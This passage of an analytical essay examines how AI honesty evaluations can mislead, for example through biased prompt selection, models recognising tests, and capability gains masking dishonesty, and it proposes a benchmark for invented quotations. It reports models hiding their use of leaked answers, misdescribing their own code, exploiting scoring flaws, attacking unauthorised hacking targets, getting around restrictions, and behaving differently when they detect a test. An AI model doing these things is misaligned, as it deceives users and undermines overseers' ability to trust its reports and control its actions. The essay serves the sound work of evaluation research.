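The wording of a request also affects whether models admit what they did. Anthropic gave Claude models problems whose answers they could find in places they were not supposed to use, then checked whether they reported using them. The models nearly always admitted it when asked afterwards, but all of them were less likely to mention it in their original answers when the instructions called using leaked information "cheating". Even when the instructions asked for such reports, Mythos 5 left them out about a quarter of the time. A developer that calls fabrication misconduct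 could therefore get fewer admissions unless training makes it safe to admit.

### Tests that favour the newer model

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that someone built. The choice of tests can make a new model look better even if nothing has improved.

Suppose an old model and a new one are given the same 100 prompts. Each invents something on 20 of them, but only 8 prompts lead both models to do so. If the developer then tests both models on only the 20 prompts the old model failed, the old model fails all 20 and the new one fails 8. The failure rate appears to fall from 100 to 40 percent, although the two models fabricate equally often on the full set.

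Anthropic built its unavailable-tool test partly from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, and warns that this lowers Opus 4.6's score. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is fairer, because the prompts weren't chosen based on either model's failures. OpenAI's flagged conversations could have a similar bias if many of the flagged answers came from Sol. The bias would be strongest in the measure of whether a model repeats the particular error the user reported.

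A model trained on flagged cases could learn the corrections and do well on those conversations without becoming more accurate elsewhere. To check for this, a developer can test the model on cases kept out of training or build a new test after training has finished.

After training Astra, OpenAI built new tests of whether a model obeys restrictions. It does not say whether its coding-report and broken-search tests were also built after training. In one of the new tests, the model ran into a warning or was denied access while doing office work. Sol tried to get around the restriction 64 percent of the time and Astra 19 percent. Astra's training could not have included that test, so the result is good evidence that some of the improvement carried over to new situations.

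Another pair of tests shows how poorly such an improvement can carry over. After a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that the models were not authorised to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such planted targets, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

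The UK's AI Security Institute then ran its own simulated hacking problems, in which the model appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which could have made it more likely to attack. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra never did this. These tests concern hacking, but the critic raises the same objection to fixing the PDF problem.

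A fall in misleading reports can also come from greater ability. If a model fails half of its tasks and conceals half of those failures, a quarter of its reports are misleading. If its successor fails only a tenth of the tasks and conceals the same share of failures, only 5 percent are. Users are much better off, but the successor is no more honest when it fails. Similarly, a model with better text recognition would invent fewer quotations from scans because it could read more of them. To measure honesty separately from ability, testers need tasks that every model fails.

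### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra referred to being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. But awareness doesn't always lead to good behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its chain of thought and identified the scenarios as standard tests, but still took covert actions.

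Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 has caused more argument. Its researchers used an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity to review transcripts of simulated investigations. Another model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

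cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, raised two objections. The wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common awareness is, and Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

Both objections are reasonable. The 43 percent leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but did nothing about it, so awareness may be more common. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaved better in 43 percent of cases because it was being tested, since the affected choice could be trivial or could make its behaviour worse. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally regarded a situation as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

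In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task in which they could cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

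Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of runs across the larger set of tasks from which this one came, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Peralice first suspected that the graders had wrongly flagged honest solutions, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its work. The numbers in its reports differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. The model also exploited flaws in the scoring of a task that had no planted temptation. After a few days of work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its large improvement is limited to particular, recognisable opportunities to cheat.

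This is the best evidence for the critic's suspicion, because the model looks much more honest on one kind of test than on another. But the evidence concerns coding agents, and the fall from 34 to 7 percent comes from a single task.

Evaluation awareness can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, which went in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

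These results may be compatible with peralice's, because the line in that prompt hinted at the benchmark's purpose by mentioning that it measured behaviour. If so, the important question is whether the model guesses what the testers want. A broken search tool makes that easy to guess, and a newer model may do well partly because it recognises a test of honesty. A request for three quotations from a blurry magazine scan looks much more like ordinary work.

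In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models may have been aware of being tested without writing it down. For Mythos 5, Anthropic inhibited internal signals associated with being tested. Doing the same while asking a model for quotations would show whether those signals affect how often it invents quotations.

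### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he had described, including overselling and hidden failures, would be greatly reduced within a year. He gave a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually eliminated in that time.

His year ends in April 2027. The more optimistic of these outcomes already looks plausible on developers' own tests, because Anthropic's newer models hid failures far less often than Opus 4.6 did in coding sessions the company selected.

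Other evidence suggests that virtual elimination is further off. Fable 5.1 usually used leaked solutions without mentioning them, and in November peralice found Fable 5.2 misreporting its own code. Anthropic describes several of its diligence tests as simple "toy" ones and says such failures are most likely in long sessions, which many of Greenblatt's were. The fairest test of his forecasts would give new models projects as hard for them as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If testers reused his projects, the new models might misreport less only because they failed less.

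Even a large reduction in overselling might leave invented quotations as common as before. Greenblatt's forecasts would help settle the argument about quotations only if overselling and invented quotations come from the same tendency.

### A test for invented quotations

An independent group could test the critic's complaint directly, using documents that no model has seen, such as unpublished letters, private diaries and articles written for the test. The group would keep these documents off the internet and reserve some for future models, so that developers could not train on them. It would also include obscure published books, because unpublished documents cannot be used to test whether memory or a web search helps.

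The testers would use the three kinds of file that help to separate error, indifference and lying: one with a suitable sentence to quote, one without, and one the software cannot read. They would also ask for quotations from published works without attaching a file.

Testers would run every request with search on and with search off. Half of the conversations would begin with the request. In the other half, the model would first answer a broad question and then be asked to support its answer with quotations, which is where the critic reported the worst results. If the model supplied a quotation, the tester would reply that it must be an actual quotation from the source. The unreadable files should include PDFs, audio recordings and spreadsheets, since a fix for scans might not work for the other formats.

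A program would search the source for every quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. People would then sort the quotations that weren't found into altered wording, real words attributed to the wrong person or source, and sentences that appear nowhere. They would also record false claims to have read a file, because a model can quote accurately and still mislead the user about where the quotation came from, as GPT-5.1 Thinking did with Adams's article.

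Refusals should also be counted, because a model can fabricate less by answering less. Suppose an old model finds a genuine quotation for 80 of 100 answerable requests and invents one for 40 of 100 unanswerable ones. If a new model finds only 30 of those 80 and invents none, it has eliminated fabrication mostly by becoming less useful. A model that still finds all 80 and invents only 5 is a better improvement, because it fabricates much less and is just as useful.

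If a model invented nothing when tested on 300 separate documents for each kind of request, its true rate of invention could still be up to about 1 percent. If an old model invented quotations for 20 percent of such requests and a new one for 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 4 to 16 percentage points. Asking 300 questions about ten documents would give a much less certain result, because a model that fails on one question about a document is more likely to fail on others about it.

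To find out whether models behave differently when tested, the group could mention a benchmark in half of the prompts. It could also check quotations in real conversations that users have agreed to share. If a model invents quotations much more often in those conversations than in comparable tests, the tests understate the problem.

Separating lies from other inventions would require looking inside the model. Anthropic has tried a tool that takes a model's internal activity at a particular word and describes it in ordinary language. An early version of Mythos 5.1, which could not run code, wrote that one strategy for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs". For those words, the tool produced a description that mentioned a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary" and a model that had never run the experiment. If the descriptions are accurate, the model internally represented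 its claim as false while writing it. Anthropic chose the example from transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the example does not show how often this happens. Testers could apply the same tool to invented quotations, and check for false alarms by also applying it to genuine quotations from unfamiliar documents.

The results would favour different views as follows:

| Result | View it would favour |
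|---|---|
| A newer model stops inventing quotations from scanned PDFs but not from other unreadable files | The critic's view that a fix can hide a general tendency |
| Inventions fall for every kind of request, in tests and in real use, and the model still finds genuine quotations | The view that developers are making models more honest in general |
| Most inventions are attempts to recall published works, and nearly disappear when the model can read the text | Error |
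| The model invents sentences nearly as often when a suitable one is in the file as when none is | Indifference to truth |
| Inventions are concentrated where an honest answer would be a failure, with no internal sign that the model marks them as invented | Greenblatt's apparent-success-seeking |
| Inventions follow the same pattern, the model internally marks them as invented, and it makes more of them when the user seems unable to check | Lying |
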